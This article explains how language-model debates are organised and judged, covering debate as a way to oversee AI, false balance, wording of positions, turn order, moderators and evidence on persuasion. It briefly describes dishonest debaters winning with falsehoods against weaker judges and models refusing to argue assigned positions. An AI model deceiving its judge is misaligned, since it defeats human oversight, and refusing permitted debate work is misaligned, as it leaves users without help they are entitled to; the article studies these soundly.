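# Running and judging debates on contested questions with language models, and the risks of persuasive AI argument

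## What a debate run by language models is, and what it can be for

A debate run by language models is a structured exchange in which two or more instances of a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argue for different answers to the same question while a person reads or listens. The statement the models argue about is called the motion. The person may also question the models, and someone may name a winner at the end. Motions often concern contested questions, on which informed people disagree because their values differ, the evidence is limited, or both.

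Users of the social network X regularly ask Grok, the site's own chatbot, to check contested claims and judge disputes, as *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) notes. Grok gives them one answer, whereas a debate would give them opposing cases to weigh for themselves.

### A session from first speech to verdict

Suppose a resident wants a debate on the motion "The city should ban private cars from its centre". The resident, who is the user, picks three positions: ban the cars, charge them for entry, or leave things as they are. The program starts three debaters, each a separate model instance instructed to defend one of the three. Each debater argues for this assigned position, whatever the model would say if the resident simply asked for its view. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026),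 for example, used instructions that made winning "the primary objective" and forbade debaters from conceding at any point.

A moderator, which may be another model or an ordinary program, assigns turns, keeps the speakers on topic and sums up. The debate could follow the three stages used for two-sided debates in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the opening stage, the debaters write their cases without seeing each other's. One might argue for cleaner air, another that charging drivers would reduce traffic but still let a plumber's van in, and the third that shops depend on drivers. In the rebuttal stage, each debater can read and attack everything said so far. The debaters then give closing summaries. Zhang and colleagues let one side speak first in the rebuttals and the other speak first in the summaries, because speaking order can give an advantage.

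Partway through the rebuttals, the resident interrupts to ask what happens to a nurse whose shift ends after the last bus. The moderator has to decide who answers this interjection and when.

A judge may then give a verdict on which side argued better or which side is right. These verdicts can differ. For example, the resident may think that the debater for the charge argued best and still want the ban. The judge can be the resident, an audience, or a language model (a model judge).

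### Where the idea came from

Project Debater, which IBM began in 2012, predates today's chatbots and worked differently. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of separate modules that searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, matched rebuttals to the opponent's speech and arranged the results into paragraphs. In February 2019 the system argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. Each side gave speeches of four, four and two minutes. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the debater who gained more support between the two votes won. Synced (2019) reported that support for Natarajan's side rose from 13% to 30%, so he won. Yet almost 60% of the audience said that the machine had enriched their knowledge, against 20% for him.

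*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Two AI agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent for winning. In the paper's example, the agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of the passport problem and only has to settle the last point on which the agents disagree.

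The scheme assumes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported this assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge with limited computing power who can only check a finished answer can solve problems in the class NP. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, it can solve problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. A judging program that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each claimed a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

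This proposal differs from the car-ban session in two ways. First, the question of which digit is shown has a right answer. Second, in the full version of the game, the agents choose what to argue for and may even choose the same answer, whereas assigning positions forces someone to defend the weaker case. Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

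The third line of work, multi-agent debate, is a way to get better answers out of a model. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds until they converged. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, against 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote among copies that didn't see one another's answers. Later results have been much worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that on a set of common-sense questions, debate always lowered accuracy compared with a vote taken beforehand. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one small model scored 20.7% on hard arithmetic problems after debate and 48.3% when each copy just rechecked its own work. The 2023 gains are therefore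 a poor reason to build a debate platform now.

This third line still dominates the research literature. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies published from 2023 to 2025, which contain 151 distinct set-ups. A single judge appears in 38.4% of the set-ups, a summariser in 21.9% and a moderator (called a "leader" in the survey) in 17.2%. Only 6.0% include a verifier, which checks whether statements are correct. Debaters speak one at a time in 42.4% of the set-ups and simultaneously in 47.0%. The debaters decide the outcome themselves in 52.3%, often by majority vote, and a judge decides it in 39.1%. The survey excludes debates with a human participant, so it does not cover the resident and her nurse.

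### Questions with and without an answer key

Anyone can check the outcome of a debate on an arithmetic problem against the known solution, but the car-ban motion has no known solution. Parts of it can be checked, such as whether traffic fell in cities that introduced a charge. Someone who accepts all of those facts still has to decide how to weigh the nurse's journey home against the air outside a primary school, and no data set can supply the correct weights.

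Debate researchers have known about this spread from the start. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists solving a system of equations, choosing a restaurant and picking the better of two immigration policies as possible subjects, and notes that it is easy to tell who won for only some questions. Most experiments have nonetheless used questions closer to the equations. They usually measure success by answer quality or judging accuracy, according to *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), and Motger and colleagues link the focus on general knowledge and mathematics to ease of scoring. A finding that debate raises accuracy by ten points is therefore relevant to the factual claims in a car-ban debate but has little bearing on whether to ban the cars.

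Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, put 50 survey questions on political and social issues to groups of two or three models, which answered separately and then replied to each other under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Depending on the group, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet in more than nine comparisons out of ten, a model's final choice was the same as its first. Much of the apparent disagreement in such a debate therefore comes from the organiser's instructions, and a reader should not take it as a sign of how divided the models are, let alone how divided people are.

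### Four purposes

**Informing a user.** The resident wants to understand the issue before the council votes. She needs to hear every serious position, including the charge, with plenty of room for interjections. She may not need a winner. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Khatib, 2026) describes a tool built for this kind of use, in which a moderator assigns roles to several models, manages turns and keeps a running summary of agreements and open questions. The debate succeeds if she can afterwards give the best case for each position, including the ones she rejects, and knows which facts are in dispute, whether or not she changed her mind. Participants in the ArgsBase user study found the tool "perspective-enhancing", which is encouraging but records only an impression. A more direct measure is the range of arguments presented. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*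 (2025) describes a bot meant to widen that range by adding missing arguments. Widening the range risks false balance, which is the presentation of two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

**Training the user's own arguing.** Here the resident takes a side and the model opposes her. In PolyDebate, a practice system for English debate by Yin, Kuan and colleagues (2026), the learner goes through an opening speech, cross-examination, rebuttal and closing against an AI opponent. Cards suggest techniques, and the learner gets feedback after each turn. The designer also has to choose what kind of arguing to teach. *ArguAgent* (2026), on science classrooms, distinguishes deliberative argument, in which people explore an issue and engage with other views, from disputative argument, in which they try to win. Either way, the tool succeeds if the user argues better without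 it. Ten students tried PolyDebate and rated it well, but Yin and colleagues leave measuring learning gains to future work. That gap is serious because help can raise performance while harming learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which high-school pupils with unrestricted AI help did better in mathematics practice than pupils who never had it, but worse once they had to work on their own. A tutor designed to guide the pupils largely avoided this harm.

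**Reaching a verdict.** A debating society might want to know who argued the car ban best, and an official might want to know which of two traffic forecasts is right. Both need strict rules and equal time, and an interjection that troubles only one side becomes a problem. A verdict on the forecasts succeeds if it is accurate, which can be checked once the traffic has been counted. For the debating contest, the best available evidence of a sound verdict is that independent judges agree on it and that it stays the same when the speaking order changes. Zhang and colleagues had three experienced judges from outside the project vote separately, and also used an automatic scoring system. Some contests will still not produce a useful result, because in competitive debate, as Slonim and colleagues remark, "often there is no clear winner".

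**Winning people over.** A campaign for the ban would count a debate as a success if it led more residents to support the ban by polling day. The campaign doesn't need a strong opponent, though it may well want one who looks strong. A platform meant to inform people would have to treat the same shift in opinion as a possible fault in the debate.

These aims conflict in the details of design. The 2018 game follows a single line of argument to one decisive point and deliberately leaves out other considerations. This suits a judge who has one question to settle, but a resident who wanted to see the whole issue would learn mostly about passports and miss the rest.

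### How to tell whether a debate did anything

Support for Natarajan's side rose from 13% to 30%, a gain of 17 percentage points that more than doubled its share in relative terms. The vote cannot establish that his speeches caused the gain, because there was no comparable audience that heard something else. The starting positions were also lopsided. Since 79% of the audience already favoured the subsidy, Slonim and colleagues reckoned that the machine could win over at most 21% of the room and Natarajan at most 87%.

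A randomised experiment deals with both problems. Suppose 1,000 residents sign up, and a coin toss assigns each of them either to the car-ban debate or to a control group that reads an article about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with the motion from 0 to 100. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and car ownership, and a news story about a traffic accident that week would reach both. If the debate group averages 54 and the control group 48, the debate's persuasive effect is six points on that scale. If the residents instead voted yes or no, and 54% of the debate group and 48% of the control group backed the ban, the effect would be six percentage points.

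The choice of control group determines what an experiment can show. If the control group reads an unrelated article, the experiment can show whether the debate changed people's views at all. To test whether opposition between speakers adds anything, the experiment has to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed, as in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). When the aim is training, participants have to be tested after the help ends. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) had participants practise ten fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without, then gave all of them six more to solve unaided.

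Any such difference also has a margin of error. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had practised a game with AI help later played alone and held 0.25 more discs per game than people who had practised without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more, so the help may have had no effect or even done some harm. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If the car-ban debate moved half of its readers ten points towards the ban and half ten points away, the measured effect would be zero.

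## Choosing the question, the positions and the debaters

### Whether the question is open

Giving two positions equal time suggests that both deserve it. Journalists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A programme that interviews one climate scientist and one person who denies climate change can leave its audience thinking that scientists are divided. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces this false balance to a well-meant wish to let audiences form their own opinions. The mistake is to treat facts as if they were opinions. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticises coverage from September 2025 that presented the US president's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

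Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people can correct for false balance when they can see the true numbers. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one economic statement and the percentages of an expert panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 93% of the economists agreed with it while 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also saw one comment from an economist on each side. They perceived less agreement on the statements with a strong consensus, even though the percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide policy. The comments made little difference on statements that divided the panel.

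Telling a debate's audience how many experts hold each view may therefore not be enough to protect them. Imundo and Rapp got a more hopeful result in three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered perceived consensus even when they appeared alongside the consensus view, but the drop disappeared when participants then read a statement about the weight of the evidence. Timing probably doesn't explain the difference, because Koehler showed the percentages before the comments to some people and after them to others, and the order had no effect on perceived agreement.

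The experiments closest to a staged debate are in Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. In three experiments, 887 participants, mostly students, read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion. Each time, the vaccine denier lowered viewers' intention to get vaccinated. A rebuttal from a science advocate reduced this effect. Having five advocates against one denier, instead of three against three, made no reliable difference. A short warning about false balance before the discussion helped slightly, but in one of the two experiments that tested it, the benefit did not extend to viewers' general attitude to the vaccine.

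A good argument for airing a weak case anyway is that people who hold a false belief already hear it unopposed elsewhere, and a debate at least puts a rebuttal next to it. Schmid and colleagues' finding that rebuttals worked gives this some support. But their viewers had just read that the vaccine was recommended, so they had little to learn from the discussion and plenty of room to be misled by it. They also weren't committed deniers, so whether a debate would help such people remains open. An organiser who stages a debate on a settled factual question for a general audience should expect some harm, and so far has no measured benefit to set against it.

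The debate format is a bigger source of false balance than the models' own inclinations. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models answer users who are sceptical of science, and none resorted to false balance. One, Llama, used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus. A debate with assigned positions overrides this behaviour by instructing one instance to argue against the consensus.

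Some models refuse to argue the position they are assigned. William Grant encountered this in a four-week project for a 2024 AI alignment course run by the training organisation BlueDot. He wanted to know how much more capable than its judge a debater must be to win with a falsehood, such as convincing GPT-3.5 that London is the capital of France. The models would not argue the incorrect side, so he instead built a web tool in which users choose any topic and assign positions to two models, and a third model judges.

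Refusals are a poor way to screen motions, though. Grant's observations were preliminary, and other researchers have had no trouble getting models to debate factual questions. *Arguing for the truth* describes experiments in which models roughly as capable as Claude 2 debated questions about a passage that the judge could not see. A model might also refuse an open question because it sounds offensive.

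A better test is to ask what the two sides would still have to argue about if both accepted the best available evidence.

- **Settled:** nothing would be left. "Do vaccines cause autism?" is an example. The tool should explain the evidence and not stage a debate.
- **Value-based:** almost everything would be left, as with "Clean air matters more than the freedom to drive". A debate suits such a motion well.
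- **Partly factual:** some of the dispute would go and some would stay. Most policy motions belong here, including the car ban. The organiser should pick out the factual claims and find out where experts stand on each one before the debate starts.

In the Economic Society of Australia's *National Economic Panel*, 96% of the economists polled agreed that congestion charges leave people better off on average, provided that the revenue goes to lowering other taxes. Few economists in the United States and Europe disagreed either. The Australian panel's comments show much less agreement on whether the charges are fair, so the debater defending the status quo can fairly argue that a charge would hurt low-paid workers. If it argues that charges make people worse off on average, the resident needs to know that nearly all the economists in the poll thought otherwise. She also needs to know the condition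 about taxes, because her city might spend the money on trams instead.

Learning more about a policy may not change many minds, though. Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, surveyed residents before and after New York introduced a congestion charge in January 2025. They learned more about the charge, but support rose only from 38% to 41%.

When a motion is already settled, an organiser can sometimes reword it into an open question. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* discusses a 2018 BBC local radio debate on "Is climate change real?" and suggests asking instead which measures governments should put first. Cases are harder when most experts lean one way but a sizeable minority does not. No experiment has shown at what level of expert agreement a debate begins to mislead, so someone has to choose a threshold and should state it.

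### The positions and their wording

AI Roundtable, a free website from the company Opper, lets models choose their own positions. Users have asked it more than 30,000 questions, according to Opper's *AI Roundtable* page. A user enters a question with a list of possible answers and picks from over 200 models. According to Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable*, each model chooses an answer independently and gives its reasons. In debate mode, models that disagree then see one another's votes, reasons and names, and can change their answers. If they all agreed in the first round, there is no debate. Another model writes the summary.

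One user proposed abolishing cars in favour of bicycles and public transport. All six models voted no, so Opper's *To combat global warming, people's means of transportation should be limited* contains six arguments against the idea and none for it. Wunderlich regards agreement among five leading models as a stronger signal than any single answer. That may be true of factual questions, unless the models share the same mistake, but agreement doesn't help a resident who wants to hear the best case for a car ban.

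After assigning positions, the organiser must decide how many to include. DebateOS's *Should Cars Be Banned in City Centers?*, a page for people preparing debates, offers two, "Ban" and "Do not ban". Having two sides keeps the contest simple, but the second combines people who want to charge drivers with people who want no change. Suppose that of 100 residents, 40 prefer a ban, 35 a charge and 25 the present arrangement. If everyone who prefers something else votes against the ban, it loses by 60 to 40, and residents appear content with the current traffic. But if the same residents vote on whether anything should change, change wins by 75 to 25.

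A third position also gives each debater more to prove. When the only choices are a ban and the present arrangement, the debater for the ban can make much of its case by describing foul air and blocked streets. If a charge is also an option, that debater has to explain why a ban would be better, perhaps because rich drivers could pay the charge and keep driving in. The debater for the present arrangement has to answer two reforms instead of one. However, each debater gets a third of the speaking time instead of half, and two of them may spend most of theirs attacking the same opponent. A fourth position is worth adding only if people actually hold it and would not be satisfied with any of the other three.

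AI Roundtable also shows how a missing position can hide agreement. In Opper's *Should highways remain free?*, five models voted three to two for yes, but two of the yes voters also accepted congestion charges on particular stretches of road. The fixed answers did not include that view. The result also changed when the same five models answered the same question in a separate Opper poll. They voted three to two for no, because one of them, Sonar Pro, voted no instead of yes. In the debate, Sonar Pro wrote that it was maintaining its yes vote, which suggests that its first answer differed between the two runs before it had read any opposing arguments.

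The person who words the positions has a lot of influence over the outcome. One user asked about voting for Donald Trump and made both possible answers "Yes". The models in Opper's *Should I vote for Trump next round* voted anyway, and one said it had chosen an option only to satisfy the required format. Another user called Joe Biden "sleepy joe" in the question, and Opper's *You have to vote for Trump or sleepy joe* reported three votes out of six for Trump as a "majority".

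A program can reject identical options and flag insults. Missing options are harder to catch because the person asking may not know they exist, as a commenter pointed out in *Show HN*, the site's launch thread on the forum Hacker News. So a model should suggest further positions before the debate, and the resident can decide whether to add them. It would also help to show each position to someone who holds it and ask whether the wording is fair.

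Even when a position is well worded, two debaters may understand its terms differently and end up arguing about different plans. Campaigners in Berlin proposed to "ban" cars from the city centre, but their plan would have let each person use a private car up to 12 times a year, according to Streetsblog's *Berlin moves closer to banning cars from a downtown zone* (2025). It would also have exempted rental vehicles, people with disabilities and service vehicles such as delivery vans. The "centre" was the 88 square kilometres inside the S-Bahn railway ring, according to IamExpat's *Referendum to ban cars in central Berlin can go ahead*.

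For the invented motion, two of the arguments from the sample session depend on definitions. If the boundary leaves out the hospital, the nurse can keep driving to work. If "private cars" does not include tradespeople's vans, the plumber can still drive in under the ban, and the debater for the charge loses an argument. The organiser might therefore define the terms: the centre is everything inside the inner ring road, including the hospital; the ban runs day and night and covers all cars and vans except taxis, emergency vehicles and those of disabled drivers; and the charge is £10 a day. The charge needs a figure because £100 a day would amount to a ban for most people. Without shared definitions, the debater for the ban will describe a mild ban with generous exemptions while its opponents attack a total one. The definitions should therefore go into every debater's instructions, and the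 resident should see them before the first speech.

### Choosing and assigning the debaters

The simplest arrangement is to have one model argue every position, so that no side wins merely because it had a more capable speaker. But all three debaters then share the same prior lean, which can affect how well they argue. *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?* tested four leading models on 145 moral and opinion-based scenarios and found that debaters were more persuasive when their assigned position matched their prior beliefs. The resident might get an excellent case for the charge and only an adequate one for the ban.

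Different models may have different leans and think of different arguments, but they also differ in skill. If the strongest model defends the ban and the ban wins, nobody can tell whether the model's skill or the strength of the position decided the debate. Assigning positions by lot stops the organiser from favouring one side, and over many debates it gives each model a similar mix of strong and weak cases. In any single debate, though, one position still gets the strongest model. For the resident, using one model on all sides is probably better, if the organiser has checked it for one-sidedness. Someone who wants to rank models needs to use different models and assign their positions by lot.

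The organiser also has to decide whether to show which model is speaking. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied models that exchange answers and revise them, and found that a model's response depended partly on whether an answer was its own or another model's. Models deferred to the other model far more often than they stuck to their own answer. To prevent this bias, the researchers removed the labels showing whose answer was whose. The bias matters less for debaters told never to concede, but a model judge or a human listener could still favour a familiar name. AI Roundtable shows names in its debates, and its developer observed in the launch thread that models that changed their votes most often cited Claude Opus. Its arguments may have been better, or its name may have influenced them, and one commenter proposed rerunning debates without names to find out.

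*An AI vs AI debate tool to surface strong arguments* describes BotBicker, a small tool that picks two models and randomly assigns them opposite sides of a controversial statement. The user votes on the statement, reads both arguments and votes again. BotBicker reveals which model argued which side only after the second vote. When it was announced, it used GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Grok-3, all well behind today's models.

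The order of these steps is sensible because the first vote records a starting point that the user can't later adjust to fit the outcome. Revealing the models' names only after the second vote keeps brand loyalty from affecting it, unless the user recognises a model's style. The tool could eventually show which models more often move users towards their assigned side, but this would take a lot of debates. After 100, a success rate of 55% would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

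BotBicker's developer also hopes to detect bias, assuming that biased models will do worse when they have to argue randomly assigned sides. But a biased model could do just as well overall. Suppose one model succeeds in 70% of its debates when arguing for restrictions on cars and 30% when arguing against them, while another succeeds in 50% on either side. If each argues both sides equally often, both average 50%, though only the first model's results depend on the side. To find bias, the tool would have to compare each model's results by side, and then check them against other models' results on the same motions, since one side may simply have the better case.

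The tool also has no control group, so its results don't show how many users would have changed their votes just from thinking for five more minutes. A score for changing minds rewards a made-up statistic as much as a real one if users believe it. The second vote is useful to the resident as a prompt to ask herself what changed her mind, but it has little value as a measure of which model argues more honestly.

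### Preparing the cases

A debater with no search tool has to rely on what it learned in training, as the AI Roundtable models did at launch. This is a serious handicap in a debate on the car ban, since even a very capable model is unlikely to know the city's latest traffic counts or when the last bus leaves. Retrieval helps by having a program search a collection of documents, put the most relevant passages into the model's instructions and tell it to argue from them. Some people also use models to rehearse. In *Simulating a Cambridge Union Debate With Multi-Agent LLMs*, t1mchee describes simulating a debate before speaking in it.

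*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which was built for American policy debate, a school and college competition in which one team proposes a specific plan and the other attacks it. DeepDebater combines retrieval with a long series of preparation steps. It uses keywords to search more than three million "cards" that students have used in tournaments. Each card contains a quotation from a published source, its citation and a short summary of what the quotation is supposed to prove. The system has to tie every substantive claim to a card.

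For each part of a speech, model instances write search queries, read the results, choose evidence and draft an argument, which a reviewer instance then criticises. This loop repeats until the reviewer approves the draft or the system reaches a set limit. For the car ban, the first team's system would begin with the exact plan. Separate groups of instances would then argue that traffic does harm, that current policy won't fix it and that the ban would. Others would argue for further benefits, linking each step from fewer cars to, say, fewer asthma attacks.

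The opposing side's system reads the finished case before it prepares a reply. It can attack the evidence, argue that the ban would cause new problems, or claim that the plan does not fit the motion, a dispute that fixed definitions would largely prevent. It can also propose a "counterplan", a better alternative such as the charge. A two-sided format can therefore include a third position, but only if the opposing team chooses to raise it. For every later speech, the system works from the full transcript so far. People can take over any speech.

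Roush and colleagues evaluated DeepDebater in three ways. First, five experienced debate coaches rated three of its arguments and three written by people, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepDebater's arguments averaged 4.32 for quality and the human ones 3.65. For how faithfully the summaries matched the evidence, the averages were 4.81 and 4.05. Second, they ran DeepDebater in 20 simulated debates against opening cases written by people, with Gemini as the judge. It won nine out of ten when it opposed the plan and eight out of ten when it proposed one. Third, they had Claude and GPT-4.1 judge the same 20 transcripts. DeepDebater's reported win rate was 80% with Claude and 83% with GPT-4.1.

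The coaches' ratings are the best evidence here, but they cover very few arguments and no complete debates. Seventeen wins out of 20 is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. No whole number of wins out of 20 gives the 83% figure. The human opponents were also weaker than "human-authored" may suggest, because people had written the opening cases, but Roush and colleagues do not describe any person answering DeepDebater's attacks. None of the tests measured whether a listener changed their mind, so the word "superpersuasive" in the title goes well beyond the results.

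The card collection is also limited as a source for informing the public, because students gathered the cards to win debates. A card can show where a claim came from without showing that the claim is true or typical of the research. For the car-ban debate, a better collection would start with the council's traffic counts, the bus timetable and independent studies of bans and charges in other cities. All three debaters should be able to search the same documents and run the same number of searches. If only the debater for the ban had the air-quality data, its case would sound stronger for a reason unrelated to the merits of the ban.

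## Arranging turns, moderation and user interjections

Once the three debaters in the car-ban session have prepared their cases, the program sets the speaking order and what each debater can read before speaking. In a simultaneous round, all three write at once and see only the speeches from earlier rounds. In a sequential round, each debater also sees the speeches already given in that round. If the debater for the charge follows the debater for the ban, it can answer a point about air quality straight away.

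Whether debaters argue simultaneously or sequentially seems to matter little to a model judge's accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared the two formats on questions with known answers and found little difference. The format can affect how persuasive a debater is, however. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), most models were about equally persuasive in both formats, but GPT-4o did better in simultaneous debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash in sequential ones. When different models debate each other, the organiser's choice of format may therefore give one of them an advantage.

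In sequential rounds, the first speaker can also influence the other debaters. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) ran debates between a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral debater in all six possible orders. In the early rounds, all three expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning attitudes when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. Debaters told never to concede would probably drift less, but the first speaker would still choose what the others have to respond to. Model judges often show an order bias too, and the human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

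A fixed order makes this worse by repeating the advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied first-speaker bias by having three models speak in the same order for four rounds, so one of them opened every round. Changing the order each round takes no extra effort. Some of the set-ups that Motger and colleagues surveyed alternate between simultaneous and sequential phases, as does the car-ban session, which has simultaneous openings and sequential rebuttals.

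### Fixed turns, a moderator's choice or interruption

Fixed turns guarantee that every position gets a hearing, but they make debaters speak even when they have nothing to add, and they interrupt promising exchanges between two debaters when it is a third's turn. A moderator that chooses the next speaker can avoid both problems, but it may leave a debater out.

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) argues for a flexible approach to turn-taking. The title is a response to "stochastic parrots", critics' phrase for models that string likely words together without understanding them. A "reasonable parrot" would still not understand as people do, but it would give arguments that fit the context, support its claims with evidence and keep the conversation open. The paper sketches four such parrots. The Socratic parrot questions starting assumptions, the Cynical one rebuts,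 the Eclectic one offers alternatives and the Aristotelian one points out fallacies. They speak in no fixed order, and the user can stop at any time.

Musi and colleagues tried the same instructions on three models, with a user who wanted to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone. In the sample conversations, ChatGPT and Claude used all four parrots. Llama used only the Socratic and the Cynical, although the instructions asked for every parrot to speak. One short conversation per model is weak evidence, and a user can do without an explanation of fallacies, but in the car-ban debate a missing speaker would leave one position unrepresented.

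A freer arrangement lets models interrupt each other. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), one model sent its message in pieces, and the listening model decided after each piece whether to cut in. Without special training, the listeners cut in too early. In a word-guessing game, a small Llama model's success rate fell from 74% to 50%. Conversations also grew from 346 to 461 tokens (words or parts of words), because a premature guess often led to extra rounds.

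The researchers then simulated how conversations would continue after each possible interruption, and trained the listener to interrupt only where this saved text without harming the result. This reduced the text by 32.2%. In a debate task, where a moderator could stop the debaters once it was confident of the right answer, the text fell from 1,531 tokens to 782 with the small model listening. Telling the speakers to be concise brought it down to 829. A word limit therefore achieves nearly all of the saving, and only the resident then needs to interrupt. A moderator that stops the debate once it has reached an answer would be a poor guide for a resident who wants to hear every side.

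### Inside ArgsBase

Turkstra and colleagues at the University of Groningen presented ArgsBase in March 2026. Its moderator chooses who speaks next, but some turns are reserved for the user. The moderator, DeepSeek V3, also sets the agenda, asks for clarification and keeps the discussion on topic. Two "deliberators", Command R and Llama 3.3, discuss the question with the user, while DeepSeek R1 works in the background as an analyser.

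The deliberators have no assigned positions. Their instructions are to make proposals, defend them, answer criticism and revise their ideas, and the goal in the moderator's instructions is progress, "not debate". Using ArgsBase for debates would therefore require new instructions as well as a new topic. The word limits would also need to change, because one deliberator may write up to 75 words per turn and the other up to 150. This difference is harmless in a joint discussion but would give one side of a debate twice the space.

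Without taking part in the debate, the analyser reads the transcript and fills a side panel with a summary, a list of agreements, a list of open questions and an argument map. The instruction for the map covers each claim and the reasons behind it, but not objections. In the car-ban debate, the claim that shops depend on drivers would appear in the panel as if nobody had challenged it, so the map would need a place for rebuttals. The list of agreements would also need to change, because debaters who aren't allowed to concede will seldom say that they agree. The analyser could instead list the facts that none of them has disputed.

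Turkstra and colleagues at first left all the turn-taking to the moderator model, which had trouble following every rule. They then moved some of the rules into ordinary code. The code prevents anyone from speaking twice in a row, brings in the user at least once every three turns, and brings in any deliberator that has been silent for five turns. If none of these rules determines the next speaker, the moderator model picks one from a list that excludes whoever spoke last.

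This division of labour makes sense because the rules only require counting, which a few lines of code do correctly every time. A language model has to work out from a growing transcript who has spoken and when, while also judging which contribution would be most useful. Today's models would make fewer mistakes than DeepSeek did, but there is still no reason to use them to apply the rules.

The rule that the user must speak at least once every three turns needs adjusting for three debaters. Only two of them can speak between the resident's turns, so she will keep interrupting the round before the third has replied. A user turn after each full round would work better. ArgsBase also unlocks the text box only when it is the user's turn, so a resident who thinks of a question about the nurse during a speech would have to remember it until then.

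### What twelve satisfied users show

Turkstra and colleagues recruited 12 paid participants through the research website Prolific. Each held several discussions on topics of their choice, then rated nine statements and answered seven open questions. All 12 agreed that the tool was easy to use and helped them consider multiple perspectives. Eleven wanted to use such a system again, and one was neutral. One participant complained that the models' replies sometimes matched the user's own views too closely. Turkstra and colleagues also worried that the models might be saying what the user wanted to hear or disagreeing only superficially.

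No control group rated a single chatbot or a plain list of arguments for and against, and either might also have scored 12 out of 12. Every statement on the form was favourable to the tool, which made it easier to agree than to disagree. Even as a survey of opinion, 12 out of 12 is compatible with about a quarter of all such users disagreeing. Participants could report feeling that they had reasoned better, but nobody tested their reasoning.

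A better study would give half the participants ArgsBase and the other half a single chatbot for the same length of time. Everyone would then write the best case they could against their own view, and markers who did not know which tool each person had used would grade the responses. Turkstra and colleagues say they still need to compare ArgsBase with single-model tools.

### One person among several models

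A user who joins a debate among three models is outnumbered. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people by having 94 participants discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots in a group always held the same view, which matched the participant's on one topic and opposed it on the other. Each group made the same arguments as the single chatbot, divided among its members.

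People who faced three chatbots that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five disagreeing chatbots did not shift opinions reliably more than one did, perhaps because so much opposition made people hold more firmly to their views, though Song and colleagues did not measure this. When the chatbots agreed with people, their views became more extreme with five chatbots than with three.

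Participants felt more pressure to agree with five chatbots than with one, but they did not find the arguments more convincing. This suggests that they were swayed partly by the number of chatbots rather than by the reasons given. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because each group had only about 30 people and the advantage of three chatbots over one appeared on only one of the two topics. The people who faced five chatbots were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people in that group reported more pressure.

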